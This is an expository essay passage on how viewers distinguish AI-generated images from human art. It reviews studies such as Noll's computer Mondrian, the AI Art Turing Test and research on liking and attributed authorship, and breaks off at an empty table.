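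Image generators sometimes add ideas that weren't in the prompt. *Organic or Diffused* (2024), a study of how well artists and others recognize AI-generated art, reports that DALL-E 3 tended to elaborate on prompts and add extraneous detail, so the researchers had to tell it to follow each prompt exactly. If a user asks only for "something surprising", it is much less clear that a person had the idea. A viewer who sees only the finished picture can't tell how much of it the user asked for.

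An odd subject is stronger evidence of AI when the picture is presented as a photograph. A painter can invent a dog in a spacesuit, but a photographer needs something in front of the camera, so odd scenes are less common in real photographs than in paintings. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a public guide, lists unlikely scenarios among the signs of AI. Viewers of the fake pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket had this kind of reason to check whether he had ever worn one.

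An odd combination of subjects is a limited cue that an image was made by AI. Photographers stage improbable scenes, as Philippe Halsman did in *Dalí Atomicus* (1948), where the painter Salvador Dalí, three cats and a stream of water hang in the air. Newspapers also print photographs because the events in them are unusual, so odd scenes are more common in the news than in life. Most convincing AI images lack this cue, since implausible scenes were rare among the images that people often misjudged in Kamali and colleagues' experiment.

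### Noll's random Mondrian

People took disorder as a sign of human creativity long before text-to-image systems existed. *Human or Machine* (Noll, 1966) compared Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917) with a computer-generated imitation. Mondrian's painting consists of short vertical and horizontal bars, shorter near the top, inside a circle with cropped edges.

Noll programmed an IBM 7094 computer to place bars at random within a circle. Each bar was equally likely to be vertical or horizontal, and its length and width varied at random within fixed limits. The program shortened the bars near the top, as Mondrian had done. Noll adjusted it by trial and error until the picture looked reasonably similar overall to Mondrian's painting, though still visibly more random. He then photocopied both pictures so that print quality would not reveal which was which.

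He showed the pair to 100 people, all but two of them employees of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and asked which picture the computer had made and which they preferred. Only 28% identified the computer picture, and 59% preferred it. The order of the questions made no reliable difference to either answer.

A result of 28% in a paired test is well below the 50% expected from guessing (d′ of about −0.82), so people noticed the difference but misread it. According to Noll, the clerks, typists and secretaries in particular expected a computer to produce something mechanical and orderly. They associated randomness with human creativity, so they took Mondrian's more orderly painting for the machine's work. Only 13% of these 31 non-technical employees were right, compared with 35% of the 69 engineers, scientists, technicians and programmers, who Noll thought had paid less attention to the difference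 in randomness.

The gap between the technical and non-technical groups is less certain than the paper suggests. Noll reports a chi-square value of 149.8, but in a two-by-two table of 100 people the value can't exceed 100. His percentages imply a value of about 4 or 5, so a gap this large would arise by chance perhaps 2% to 4% of the time. The non-technical group included only one man. Noll found no reliable difference between men and women among the technical staff, but he acknowledged that the groups differed in other ways, such as education. He used only one painting and one random pattern, and his participants had little or no art training.

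The same reasoning applies to the disorder in Noll's bars, although the bars don't depict anything and so have no incongruous subject. It depended on what people thought computers were like. A typist who associated computers with orderly calculation would give randomness a high h and a low a, while one of Gajewska's participants who associated AI with chaotic mixtures would do the opposite. The popular view of machines at the time can therefore determine whether people take disorder as a sign of a human or a machine.

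The disorder in the computer picture was a human decision. Noll stresses that people conceived both patterns and that the computer was only a medium controlled by its programmer. Schubbach, in *AI and Art*, goes further and questions Noll's choice between human and machine. In his view, people had to do a great deal of work on the generated image, and then make that work invisible, before anyone could treat the image as the machine's product and compare it with a painting.

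### Surrealism and collage

Surrealist painters deliberately combined things that do not belong together. In René Magritte's *Time Transfixed* (1938), a steam locomotive comes out of a fireplace in an otherwise ordinary room. Anyone who took an incongruous subject as proof of machine error would mistake this painting for an AI image, even though Magritte painted every part of the scene clearly and consistently.

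Surrealism seems to support the view that odd combinations of subjects come from human imagination, although the Surrealists also looked for ways to avoid planning. In the drawing game exquisite corpse, each player adds part of a figure to a folded sheet without seeing what the others drew. The players know what their own parts represent, but none of them intends the combination. Suspicious viewers are therefore wrong to assume that only machines combine things without understanding the whole.

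Cut-and-paste collage also joins parts from different sources. The AI Art Turing Test included a collage, *Replacement Parts*, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to Kara Walker. The test listed it as "Flailing Limbs", and 79% of respondents correctly judged it human. One of them, the blogger at Coagulopath, described the cut-outs as chaotic but with a consistent internal logic, and also noticed torn white edges that looked like a human slip. This is more careful than calling the collage creative, because the blogger accepted that the subject was strange and considered whether the parts still made sense together.

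Other pictures in the test with strange or imaginary subjects received very different answers, as Chen and colleagues' figures show:

| Picture | Maker | Respondents who judged it human |
|---|---|---|
| *Replacement Parts*, collage | Human | 79% |
| *The Maiden and the Unicorn*, Domenichino, 1602 | Human | 75% |
| Print from *Le Lézard aux plumes d'or*, Joan Miró, 1971 | Human | 74% |
| *Victorian Megaship*, digital picture | Human | 16% |
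| *Mobile Home*, listed as "Turtle House" | AI | 21% |
| *Built For The Princess*, listed as "Minaret Boat" | AI | 17% |
| "Angry Crosses" | AI | 81% |

These percentages range from 16% to 81%, which suggests that an unusual subject doesn't push everybody in one direction. Respondents mostly judged the fresco-like unicorn, the print and the collage to be human-made. They mostly attributed the fantasy scenes with a digital look to AI, including the ship that a person had made. Style is a more likely explanation than subject, but these few pictures differ in too many ways to prove it. A proper test would show the same turtle house as a seventeenth-century painting, a collage and a digital illustration.

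Viewers also have trouble telling a generator's mistake from a painter's decision in a style where artists distort faces on purpose. Most respondents thought "Angry Crosses" was made by a person, even though the blogger at Coagulopath thought that one eye was deformed for no reason and that the generator seemed to have left some letters unfinished.

People also make indeterminate pictures. Hertzmann cites the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who observed that every interpretation a viewer tries of a Cubist painting conflicts with another part of it. The painter Gerhard Richter has said that viewers stay interested in a picture partly because they are frustrated at finding nothing familiar in it. Being unable to work out what a modern painting depicts is therefore little help in judging whether a person made it.

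### Ilzo's critique of "Ancient Gate"

Before publishing his test, Alexander tried an early version on a friend who makes digital art under the name Ilzo. She identified AI pictures that he had thought were hard to spot. One was Piotr Binkowski's "Ancient Gate", which shows a ruined gateway. Alexander particularly liked it and asked her what was wrong with it.

Ilzo objected to the details rather than the subject, because "when real pictures have details, the details have logic to them". The gate had patches of red and blue paint that suggested wear, but she couldn't tell what it had looked like when new. With all its paint, she thought, it would resemble a pile of shipping containers. The ornaments didn't represent anything, even in worn form. Three disks on the left, centre and right seemed to belong together, yet they differed in size and colour. The left column had a kind of door under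 a massive lintel, while the right column, where one would expect a match, had two and a half arches that trailed off. Above the entrance, a row of protruding squares started in a regular pattern and then became irregular.

The blogger at Coagulopath independently noticed steps that led nowhere and errors of symmetry in the same picture. But the blogger also thought the style looked like DALL-E 3's and found the colours kitsch, so incoherence wasn't the only reason for judging the picture to be AI-made.

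According to Ilzo, when human artists don't know what a detail should be, they leave it visibly vague. Someone painting a distant crowd, for example, may suggest the faces with a few dabs. Ilzo thinks people are drawn to look closer at AI art and are then disappointed. Her cue is therefore detail that is sharp but makes no sense. Neither a blurred ornament on a gate nor a sharp one in the shape of a lion would suggest to her that an image was made by AI.

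Unlike the argument from incongruous subjects, this one includes a reason to expect one maker to produce the feature more often. An artist who draws a sharp ornament has to decide where every line goes, which is tedious without some idea of what the ornament is, so it is easier to leave it vague. A generator can produce a sharp detail without extra work or any idea of what the detail represents.

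Hertzmann offers a compatible explanation for generative adversarial networks. He suggests that these systems arrange objects in a scene, form them, and then add colour, texture and light. Because the objects need not be complete or have clear boundaries, their parts and textures can run into one another. He compares the result to a colouring book with no closed outlines, or to a puzzle assembled from pieces of several puzzles. He presents this as a hypothesis, and diffusion models work differently. But he expects something similar from any generator powerful enough to recombine what it has learned and not yet good enough to do so consistently.

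Ilzo's rule has exceptions. Film model makers cover spaceships with greebles, small parts whose only purpose is to make the ship look large and complicated. Illustrators do the same with imaginary machines, and a tired or inexperienced artist can copy half an ornament and forget the rest. M. C. Escher drew buildings whose parts are sharp and convincing but can't fit together in space. Viewers usually infer that Escher intended these contradictions because everything else in the picture leads up to them.

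The results for "Ancient Gate" also aren't evidence that most people respond to incoherence. Nearly everyone identified it correctly, whether or not they notice details in ornaments as Ilzo does. Many may have gone by its digital look, since they answered "AI" for most digital-looking pictures.

### Whether incoherent details are the better cue

*Organic or Diffused* comes closest to comparing the two cues. The researchers collected 280 works by human artists in seven styles, then ran captioning software on a sample of them to produce prompts for five AI generators. The AI pictures therefore had much the same subjects as the human ones, so odd combinations could not have helped much in telling them apart.

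Each participant judged 20 images, one at a time. The 177 crowdworkers were right 59% of the time, the 3,803 professional artists 75%, and the 13 expert artists 83%. The artists must have relied on something other than subject. When the researchers asked what had influenced their judgments, the professionals most often chose "consistency" for anime, cartoons and fantasy art. For fantasy pictures, they mentioned armour and symbols that should have been symmetrical but weren't. The experts described design elements that made no sense or blended into each other, much as Ilzo had.

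The professionals' scores across styles fit this explanation. They were right about 82% of the time on fantasy art and cartoons, but 66% of the time on oil and acrylic paintings. Loose brushwork leaves fewer details that a generator could get wrong and a viewer could check. Familiarity could also explain the difference. The crowdworkers showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

The experts' explanations may be unreliable, because people can be wrong about why they chose an answer. The researchers also showed the experts the six AI images that had fooled the most professionals and asked how they would identify them as AI. The experts found many faults, such as strands of hair that floated free of a woman's head and a perfectly round, clean moon in an otherwise messy painting. But they were looking for faults because they had been asked to explain how the pictures could be identified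 as AI. The exercise would have been more informative if the researchers had included six human works and not told the experts which were which.

Some human works would probably have failed the same inspection. The experts called about 21% of human works AI-generated and 15% of AI works human. When they learned which human works they had misjudged, many said they had noticed real inconsistencies and blamed them on a machine. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the latch in the window's shadow was slightly out of line with the latch on the window, apparently because the artist had not paid attention.

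Coagulopath's blogger made the same kind of mistake. Four of the six errors were human works that looked AI-generated. The blogger rejected Charles-François Daubigny's *Banks of the Oise at Auvers* (1863) because the reflections in the river seemed wrong, although 74% of respondents correctly judged it human. Another was a digital picture of a sports car that seemed to have no doors. The blogger wrote down these reasons later, from memory, so some may be hindsight. Even so, the blogger scored 44 out of 50, which suggests that checking how details fit together can work well, though it also leads to some false accusations.

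Larger groups provide weaker evidence that details are more useful than subjects. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who said they mainly looked for small errors got 61.9% right, compared with 58.9% for those who mainly guessed which themes a human would paint. But respondents chose their own strategies, and "small errors" includes malformed hands as well as meaningless ornaments. Alexander's screening should also have made looking for errors less effective than usual.

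Incoherent details take time to find. They overlap with what Kamali and colleagues call functional implausibilities. For 32.8% of AI images with such flaws, between 40% and 60% of answers were right. This was true of only about a fifth of images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. The researchers also show three AI images that people identified more often when they had longer to look. After one second, only 27%, 38% and 44% of answers identified them as AI-generated, compared with 70%, 65% and 82% after twenty seconds.

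The share of AI images that people identified correctly less than half of the time fell from 43% after one second of viewing to 17% after twenty. Some of the improvement must have come from hands, skin and other cues, but incongruous subjects probably contributed little, because people need only a moment to see that a dog is wearing a spacesuit.

We have good reason to think that senseless details distinguish AI images from human ones better than odd combinations of subjects do. But none of these studies measured how often such details occur in both kinds of image, so we have no reliable estimate of how well they distinguish the two. Kamali and colleagues marked flaws only in AI images, and the artists in *Organic or Diffused* explained their overall impressions.

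Researchers could measure it with a method from *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images* (2020). In that study, participants saw an image for a fixed time and described what it contained. The researchers then used the entropy of the answers to summarize how ambiguous the image was. Entropy measures how widely answers spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i. If everybody calls an ornament a lion, the entropy is zero. If a quarter say lion, a quarter leaf, a quarter face and a quarter shell, it is 2 bits.

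To test Ilzo's claim, researchers could cut small, sharp details out of AI and human pictures in the same style and ask people to name each detail without telling them its source. If she is right, the answers should vary more for the AI details. Blurred details would serve as a control, because she expects human artists to leave those unclear too. Researchers would also need to control for abstract ornament, since people may disagree about what to call a decorative pattern even when it makes sense on a wall.

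Researchers would need to repeat such a test as generators improve. Hertzmann imagined an "Uncanny Ridge", a stage at which generators are good enough to produce realistic new scenes but still bad enough to leave many of them indeterminate. After that stage, he expected their pictures to look more and more ordinary, so that artists would have to break the systems to get strange results. Odd combinations of subjects, such as a dog in a spacesuit, won't become rarer in the same way, because a better generator will still draw them for anybody who asks.

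## Creativity, intention and liking as signs of a human maker

Some viewers credit a picture to a person because of the effect it has on them. Chen and colleagues quote a respondent in the AI Art Turing Test who answered "human" because "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". This cue depends partly on the viewer, so it can't be checked by zooming in, the way Ilzo checked the ornaments on "Ancient Gate".

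### Four judgments that viewers run together

Viewers who call a picture creative may mean that it is original, that somebody intended it to look this way, that it moves them, or that they like it. These judgments are easy to confuse because a great painting may earn all four, but a picture can have one of these qualities without another. A forger intends every stroke of a copied Vermeer, but the copy is not original. Spilled paint can form an original pattern that nobody intended. A photograph of a disaster can move people who would never say they liked it, and people can like a wallpaper pattern that doesn't move them.

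East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study at the university in which people had similar emotional responses to human and AI artwork but thought the human work was worth more.

Each judgment therefore needs its own reason to count as evidence of a human maker. Originality is hard to judge without knowing what already exists. Nautilus' *AI Art Is Human Art* mentions studies in which generators did poorly at producing novel images, especially without much human input. If that holds generally, an original picture suggests that a person was involved, but that person may only have written the prompt. An impression of intention seems to be more direct evidence, since only something with a mind can intend anything. Being moved by a picture and liking it are the viewer's responses, so they are evidence of a human maker only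 if human work produces them more often than AI work does.

### The argument from quality to a person

The reasoning behind all four cues is roughly this:

1. Art of this quality needs a mind.
2. Machines have no mind.
3. So a person made this picture.

Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, argue that people appreciate AI-generated art less because they think AI can neither plan and intend (agency) nor feel (experience). IAI's *There's no such thing as AI art* makes a related philosophical argument that a human artist stakes something on each decision, while an AI "stakes nothing".

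Yet very little prompting can change people's sense that a machine has a mind. *Putting the Art in Artificial* (Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which visitors to an arts centre in Brussels watched five robots draw portraits. Each robot worked from a single photograph taken at the start, but the artist had made its camera move as if glancing between the sitter and the paper, for theatrical effect. The usual bias against computer art reversed when people could watch the robots at work, apparently because the machines seemed more human.

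The first premise, that good art needs a mind, is harder to defend, even if machines have no minds. Good art may need a mind somewhere in its history, but an AI picture meets that condition, because people painted the pictures in the training data, wrote the prompt and chose which output to keep. The conclusion follows only if whatever produces the finished image must itself have a mind, and a single excellent AI picture would refute that claim.

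People who hold both premises can avoid the refutation by deciding that the AI picture isn't excellent after all. To stay consistent, they have to decide this whenever they learn that a machine made a picture they admired. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) reports four experiments consistent with this. People found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when told that AI had made it, and the effect was stronger among those who thought only humans could be creative. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* reports five studies in which people felt less awe and less empathy when they believed that AI had made a work.

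People can also find faults in a human masterpiece when they are told AI made it. In *Against AI Art*, Watson (2026) describes a blogger who posted a real Monet, said he had generated it with AI, and asked readers why it was inferior to another picture, also a real Monet. Many explained what they saw as its technical failures. The question invited them to find faults, so they might not have noticed any on their own.

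A more modest version of the argument is that pictures which seem original, intended, moving or likeable are more often human-made than AI-made. It can be true even if both premises have exceptions. Experiments can test this claim about cue validity.

### Intention in abstract paintings

The best evidence that people can see intention in a picture comes from research on abstract art. In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011) paired paintings by abstract expressionists with similar-looking ones by children, apes, monkeys and elephants. The two paintings in each of the 30 pairs shared at least two of four features (colour, line quality, brushstroke and medium), according to a summary by Ross (2011). For each pair, 40 psychology students and 32 art students said which painting they liked more and which was the better work of art.

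In *Could Your Child Really Paint That?*, Winner (2018) reports that participants judged the professional's painting to be the better of a pair 65% of the time when the paintings had no labels. The figure rose to 79% with correct labels, such as "artist" and "child", and was still 62% when the labels were swapped. Participants also mentioned planning, skill or intention more often when they had chosen the professional's work.

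These participants were judging quality rather than source, and in the unlabelled pairs they did not know that any painting was by a child or an animal. In a second study, participants knew that one painting in each pair was by a famous artist and had to identify it. They were right 63% of the time, which in a paired test is a d′ of about 0.47, close to the 0.53 of the AI Art Turing Test.

In a third study, people rated the paintings one at a time without knowing who made them. The researchers had expected the professional works to score higher on six qualities, including how much they inspired viewers or seemed to communicate with them. The professional works scored higher on only two, how intentional the painting seemed and how much visual structure it had. Winner thinks the two are related, since structure results from a series of deliberate choices. In another experiment, people choosing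 the better work looked at the professional paintings for an average of 9.17 seconds and at the others for 6.66 seconds.

*Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs* (Simkin, 2011) objects that the difference people perceived was small. Art students chose the professional's unlabelled painting as better 67% of the time, whereas people in a classic experiment judged a 100-gram weight heavier than a 96-gram one 72% of the time. The comparison is partly a joke, but the point about size is fair, and Winner herself notes that people got about a third of the paintings wrong.

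Simkin's quiz mixed famous abstract works with fakes he had made himself, and about 56,000 people identified 65.9% of the pictures correctly. This is close to the result for works by animals and children, even though Simkin, an adult, had made his fakes on purpose. People may therefore be able to recognize a professional's abstract painting without detecting whether there was a mind behind it. Some may also have recognized the famous works.

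### Whether the skill carries over to AI images

An elephant does not plan a composition, so its paintings should lack some of the structure that planning produces. An image generator can reproduce that structure without planning, because it learns from millions of pictures that people planned. If viewers infer intention from structure, they will see intention in many AI images too.

People can see intention in an image even when nobody put it there. PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human and AI made art* (2023) describes an experiment by Theresa Demmer and colleagues in which 48 participants looked at black-and-white grids of 32 by 32 squares. Artists had filled some of the grids to convey an emotion, and a noise generator had filled the others at random. Participants attributed intentions and emotions to both kinds, even though the random grids had no composition,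 but they reported stronger emotions for the artists' grids.

Whether an orderly image seems human also depends on what else could have made it. An orderly painting suggests a professional when the other possible maker is a chimpanzee, but when that maker is a computer, order can suggest the computer, as it did to Noll's participants. Similarly, in Chamberlain and colleagues' first study, people said they had recognized computer art mainly by its artificial colours and its rigid, regular lines. They seldom mentioned intention, and mostly identified human work by signs that it was made by hand, such as brushstrokes.

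So the skill that Hawley-Dolan and Winner found may only partly carry over to AI images. It should help much more with images whose details make no sense than with coherent ones. Ilzo's complaint about "Ancient Gate", for example, was in effect that nobody had meant its ornaments.

### Authenticity and feelings that viewers can't explain

In *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found across six studies that people see art as more authentic when it seems to reveal the maker's mind, meaning their lived experience and emotions as well as their intentions. In their account, originality and the artist's touch matter largely because they connect a work to somebody's mind. Edvard Munch, for example, painted *The Sick Child* several times out of recurring grief, and the later versions are not inauthentic just because an earlier one existed.

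They also use this account to explain why AI art feels inauthentic even when it is technically impressive. But people often judge authenticity by what they know about the maker, such as whether the maker lived through the events in the work. Viewers can't learn this from an unlabelled picture, which can only give the impression of a mind. To judge whether a person made it, they have to decide how far to trust that impression.

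Dillion and colleagues give the example of the artist Sol LeWitt, who wrote instructions for wall drawings that museum staff then carried out. People treat the drawings as authentic because the concept was his. By the same reasoning, an AI picture could reveal the mind of whoever wrote the prompt, as Gajewska's astronaut dog did.

Andrew Samo and Scott Highhouse found that people felt differently about human and AI paintings even when they could not tell which were which. According to Bowling Green State University's *Machine learning* (2023), they showed people paintings without mentioning AI and had them rate each one on a long list of aesthetic qualities. The human paintings scored higher, mainly on self-reflection, attraction, nostalgia and amusement. When the researchers later asked whether a person or AI had made each painting, participants were right only 50% to 60% of the time and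 had little confidence in their answers.

Samo suggests that viewers may unconsciously pick up small details that are slightly off. If so, their feelings contained information they failed to use when they judged the source. The result could also reflect the choice of pictures, since the human works included paintings by Paul Cézanne and Paul Klee, which any generator of the time would have struggled to match. Samo doubted that people could tell the difference at all if he repeated the study with newer models. In several other experiments, people preferred the AI works.

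### Favourites in the AI Art Turing Test

Scott Alexander asked respondents to name their favourite picture after they had judged all 50, so Chen and colleagues could compare which pictures people liked with which they thought were human-made. Of the 11,123 respondents, 9,152 named a favourite and also judged who made it. They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other respondents judged the same pictures.

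A gap like this could arise partly because some people answer "human" more often than others, or because some pictures look human to nearly everybody. Chen and colleagues controlled for both by including a fixed effect for each respondent and one for each picture.

Suppose half of all respondents call a certain landscape human, and a respondent named Maria answers "human" 10 percentage points more often than average. We would then expect a 60% chance that she calls it human. If the landscape is her favourite, the analysis compares her actual answer with that 60%, and does the same for everyone else's favourites. On average, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call their favourites human than predicted. The predictions can't account for anything specific to one person and one picture, such as Maria having grown up beside the river in the landscape.

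People were more likely to think a picture was human work if it was one of their favourites. The gap was almost the same for AI pictures (21.8 points) and human ones (22.4 points), and it appeared for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5.3 to 38.1 points. Hardly anybody took "Ancient Gate" for human work, but 22% of the people who liked it best did, compared with 9% of everyone else.

Chen and colleagues still found a link between liking a picture and calling it human when they tested two other explanations. People who love old paintings might call all old paintings human, so the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human. The link was still about 20 points. People might also love a famous painting and know who painted it, but the link was 22.6 points among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before.

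In terms of signal detection, liking a picture mostly changed people's response bias:

| | Human works called human | AI works called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging their own favourite | 87% | 68% | 0.66 | −0.80 |
| Other people judging the same pictures | 65% | 46% | 0.49 | −0.14 |

Respondents leaned much more towards answering "human" for their favourites, but their ability to tell human works from AI ones hardly changed. They recognized more of the human works among their favourites but also accepted many more of the AI ones as human. On the six pictures for which Alexander asked about confidence, people who believed their favourite was human were 4.8 points surer of their answer than other respondents, on a scale from 50 to 100. Those who thought their favourite was AI-made were not reliably surer than anyone else.

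### People who dislike AI art

Respondents also rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5. We might expect those who disliked AI art not to pick AI images as their favourites, or at least to recognize that the ones they picked were made by AI.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Believed their AI favourite was human | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
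| Other respondents who called those AI pictures human | 54% | 52% | 47% | 43% | 38% |
| Chose an AI favourite and believed it was human | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

The people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite less often, but still 47% of the time. AI had made 52% of the pictures in the test. Of those who chose an AI picture, 80% believed that a person had made it, so more than a third of this group had an AI favourite that they took for human work.

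The most negative respondents got 63.9% of all pictures right, more than any other opinion group, and their d′ was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for the most positive group. Yet they were more likely than the most positive group to believe that their AI favourites were human, partly because they chose AI pictures that looked human to everybody. When Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on the same AI favourites, the most negative respondents were still 8.9 percentage points more likely to believe that theirs was human.

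Respondents gave their opinions of AI art after judging the pictures, so the test could have influenced those opinions. Someone who had just seen 50 pictures and thought all the good ones were made by people would have had a reason to rate AI art poorly. Either way, people with a low opinion of AI art still admired it when they didn't know it was AI, and that low opinion may have made them more certain that anything they admired could not be AI.

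### Four explanations for the link

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why people might attribute the works they like to humans. Believing that a person made a work could make them like it more. They could treat their liking as evidence that a person made it. Some other impression, such as a sense of meaning, could lead them both to like the work and to think a person made it. Or they might want their two answers to be consistent.

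Beliefs about who made a picture can change how much people like it, as the experiments with labels show. This would also explain why the link was strongest among the people most negative about AI art, at 24.8 points, and weakest among the most positive, at 16.6. Respondents named a favourite last, so they could have looked for one among the pictures they had already decided were human. But it is harder to explain in this way why the link remained so large among people who admire AI art, unless they too prefer human work.

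Varying the order of the questions should help to separate people's beliefs about who made an image from how much they like it. In their first study, Chamberlain and colleagues had 65 people rate the attractiveness of 60 images and sort them into human-made and computer-made. Half of the images came from databases of computer art that predate today's generators. The study had 34 randomly chosen participants sort all the images before rating them, while the other 31 rated them first. The researchers expected only the people who sorted first to give lower ratings to the images they considered computer-made, because those who rated first would assume that people had made everything.

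Instead, both groups gave lower ratings to the images they thought came from a computer, and the order of the tasks made no reliable difference. The true source had no reliable effect on ratings either. Chamberlain and colleagues suggest that people may quickly like a picture and then assume that a person made it. This supports the idea that people treat liking as evidence of a human maker, although some participants could have suspected a computer while they were still rating. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of order.

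Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a poetry experiment that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024. In one part of the experiment, 230 people read five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. They rated each poem on 14 qualities and then said whether a person or an AI had written it. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point, out of seven, that they gave it for how good it was. But they gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human ones 4.18, so this tendency led them towards the wrong answer, and only 47.3% of their judgments were correct.

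Participants in this study also rated the poems before judging who wrote them, but they may already have been guessing at the author as they read, because the consent page had described the study as being about perceptions of authorship. Their beliefs could therefore have influenced their ratings. The experiment also provides evidence for such an effect. Other participants read the same poems with labels, and those who believed that named poets had written them rated them 0.81 points higher than those who believed an AI program had. In the group without labels, people rated the poems they judged human 0.89 points higher than the ones they judged AI-written. The effect of belief is large enough to account for a gap of about that size, though it may not have caused this one.

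Razak's students rated work less creative when they believed, even wrongly, that it was AI-generated. Razak takes this as a sign that labelling influenced them. But the students had supplied the labels themselves, so they may have decided that a picture was AI-made because it seemed uncreative.

Liking a picture and thinking that a person made it could both come from a third impression, such as a sense of intention. Viewers can see intention in a human painting, an AI picture or a grid of random squares. Someone who finds a picture full of meaning might both like it and think that a person made it for that reason, without either judgment influencing the other. This explanation is harder to rule out than recognition of real human works, which can't explain the link between the two judgments because the link was equally strong for AI favourites.

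People who want their answers to be consistent would produce the same link whichever question came first, so changing the order can't rule out this explanation. It seems less likely in Chamberlain and colleagues' experiment, where participants went through all 60 images before starting the second task and would have had to remember their earlier answers. In the poetry experiment, by contrast, participants judged each poem's authorship immediately after rating it.

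The evidence best supports two of these processes working together. Experiments with labels show that people's beliefs about who made a work change how much they like it. Results from people who rated works before judging who made them suggest that liking also influences belief. But none of these studies changed how much people liked a work and then measured whether they were more likely to call it human.

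### An experiment that would separate them

Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment, based on research into mood. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore showed that people in a bad mood report being less satisfied with their lives, unless they are reminded of the real cause of the mood, such as rainy weather. They had been using the mood as information about their lives and stopped once they had another explanation for it. A reminder made no such difference to people in a good mood, so an unpleasant experience may be a better test than a pleasant one.

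Researchers could play unpleasant music to half of the participants while everyone looks at the same AI-generated and human-made pictures. They would then remind a random half of the listeners that such music can make pictures seem less enjoyable. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, the music should lead to fewer "human" answers, and the reminder should undo most of that decrease. If beliefs about the maker affect enjoyment but not the other way around, the music might reduce enjoyment but should not change people's answers about who made the pictures.

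Some participants should answer only the question about the maker, so that they have no earlier rating to be consistent with. A comparison group should get an irrelevant reminder of similar length, because any interruption could change how closely people look. The music itself might make a picture seem less meaningful or less human, so the researchers would also have to measure those impressions. A separate part of the experiment could assign labels to the same works at random to measure the effect of belief.

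### AI paintings that people liked and still recognized

Liking a picture does not always lead people to answer "human". *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) found that the most attractive AI pictures were the easiest to recognize. The study paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with 50 DALL-E 2 pictures in similar styles. One group of 127 students, who did not know that AI was involved, chose the picture they liked more in each pair. Another 137 students tried to pick out the AI picture.

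The first group preferred the AI pictures and the second group recognized them, both reliably more often than chance. The AI pictures that the first group liked most also tended to be the ones that the second group recognized most often (r = 0.42). Differences in brightness, contrast and visual disorder did not explain this. The pictures were only 200 pixels wide, so participants probably couldn't see many small errors. Something about the overall look, perhaps a polish that people like but find suspicious, may have made an AI picture more attractive and easier to identify.

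This does not contradict the favourites analysis, because the two studies make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared people looking at the same picture, and found that those who liked it more than others did were more likely to call it human. Van Hees and colleagues compared different pictures, and found that the AI images with the widest appeal were easier to recognize as AI. These findings can both be true if a polished landscape looks artificial to most people but less so to those who love it.

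The AI Art Turing Test shows no clear link between liking an AI picture and taking it for human work. Most respondents judged each of the five AI pictures most often chosen as favourites to be human work. But the next two, "Ancient Gate" and a picture listed as "String Doll", were the pictures that the fewest people took for human in the whole test. Across all 26 AI pictures, the number of people who chose a picture as their favourite correlates only weakly with the share who judged it human (about 0.32), and with so few pictures this could be chance.

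### Whether liking points to a human maker

Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, had 201 participants rate AI and human images. Participants liked the AI images more, giving them an average of 59.2 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for the human ones. They could not tell the two kinds apart, and if anything thought the AI images slightly more likely to be human-made. But the more strongly they believed an image was AI-made, the less they liked it.

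The other experiments show how consistently people link liking with human work, and how little the true source has to do with it:

| | Works that people liked more, without labels | Whether people liked works more if they believed them human |
|---|---|---|
| Samo and Highhouse, as BGSU reports | human | not reported |
| Chamberlain and colleagues | no reliable difference | yes |
| Grassini and Koivisto | AI | yes |
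| van Hees and colleagues | AI | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, pictures | AI, slightly | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, poems | AI | yes |

The results in the middle column depend on which works the researchers chose. People will probably prefer the AI images if a researcher pairs minor paintings with the best of many AI outputs, and the human ones if the researcher pairs masterpieces with ordinary outputs. Grassini and Koivisto warn that their result applies only to the images they used. None of these experiments used a representative sample of the pictures people see every day, so outside these tests, liking a picture could still be a weak sign that a person made it, or that AI did.

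In the AI Art Turing Test, AI made 55.6% of people's favourite pictures and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged, so liking a picture was not a sign that a person had made it. Six of the ten most popular favourites were AI-made. The most popular, an AI picture listed as "Riverside Cafe", was the favourite of 642 people, and 69% of all respondents thought a person had made it. Based on the rates that Chen and colleagues report, respondents judged their own favourites correctly roughly 56% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures correctly roughly 59% of the time.

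## Which cues, judges and training go with accurate answers

Liking a picture didn't make respondents in the AI Art Turing Test better at judging who made it. Many respondents wrote down other reasons for their answers, some of which may have helped them more.

### The reasons people write

For six of the 50 pictures, Alexander invited respondents to explain their answer in a sentence. They wrote 49,268 explanations, which Chen and colleagues sorted by keyword. For example, an explanation containing "fingers" or "inconsistent" counted as mentioning a technical cue, and one containing "generic" or "soulless" counted as mentioning a lack of merit. An explanation could count in more than one category.

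| Kind of reason | Typical keywords | Share of explanations | How often the answer was "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
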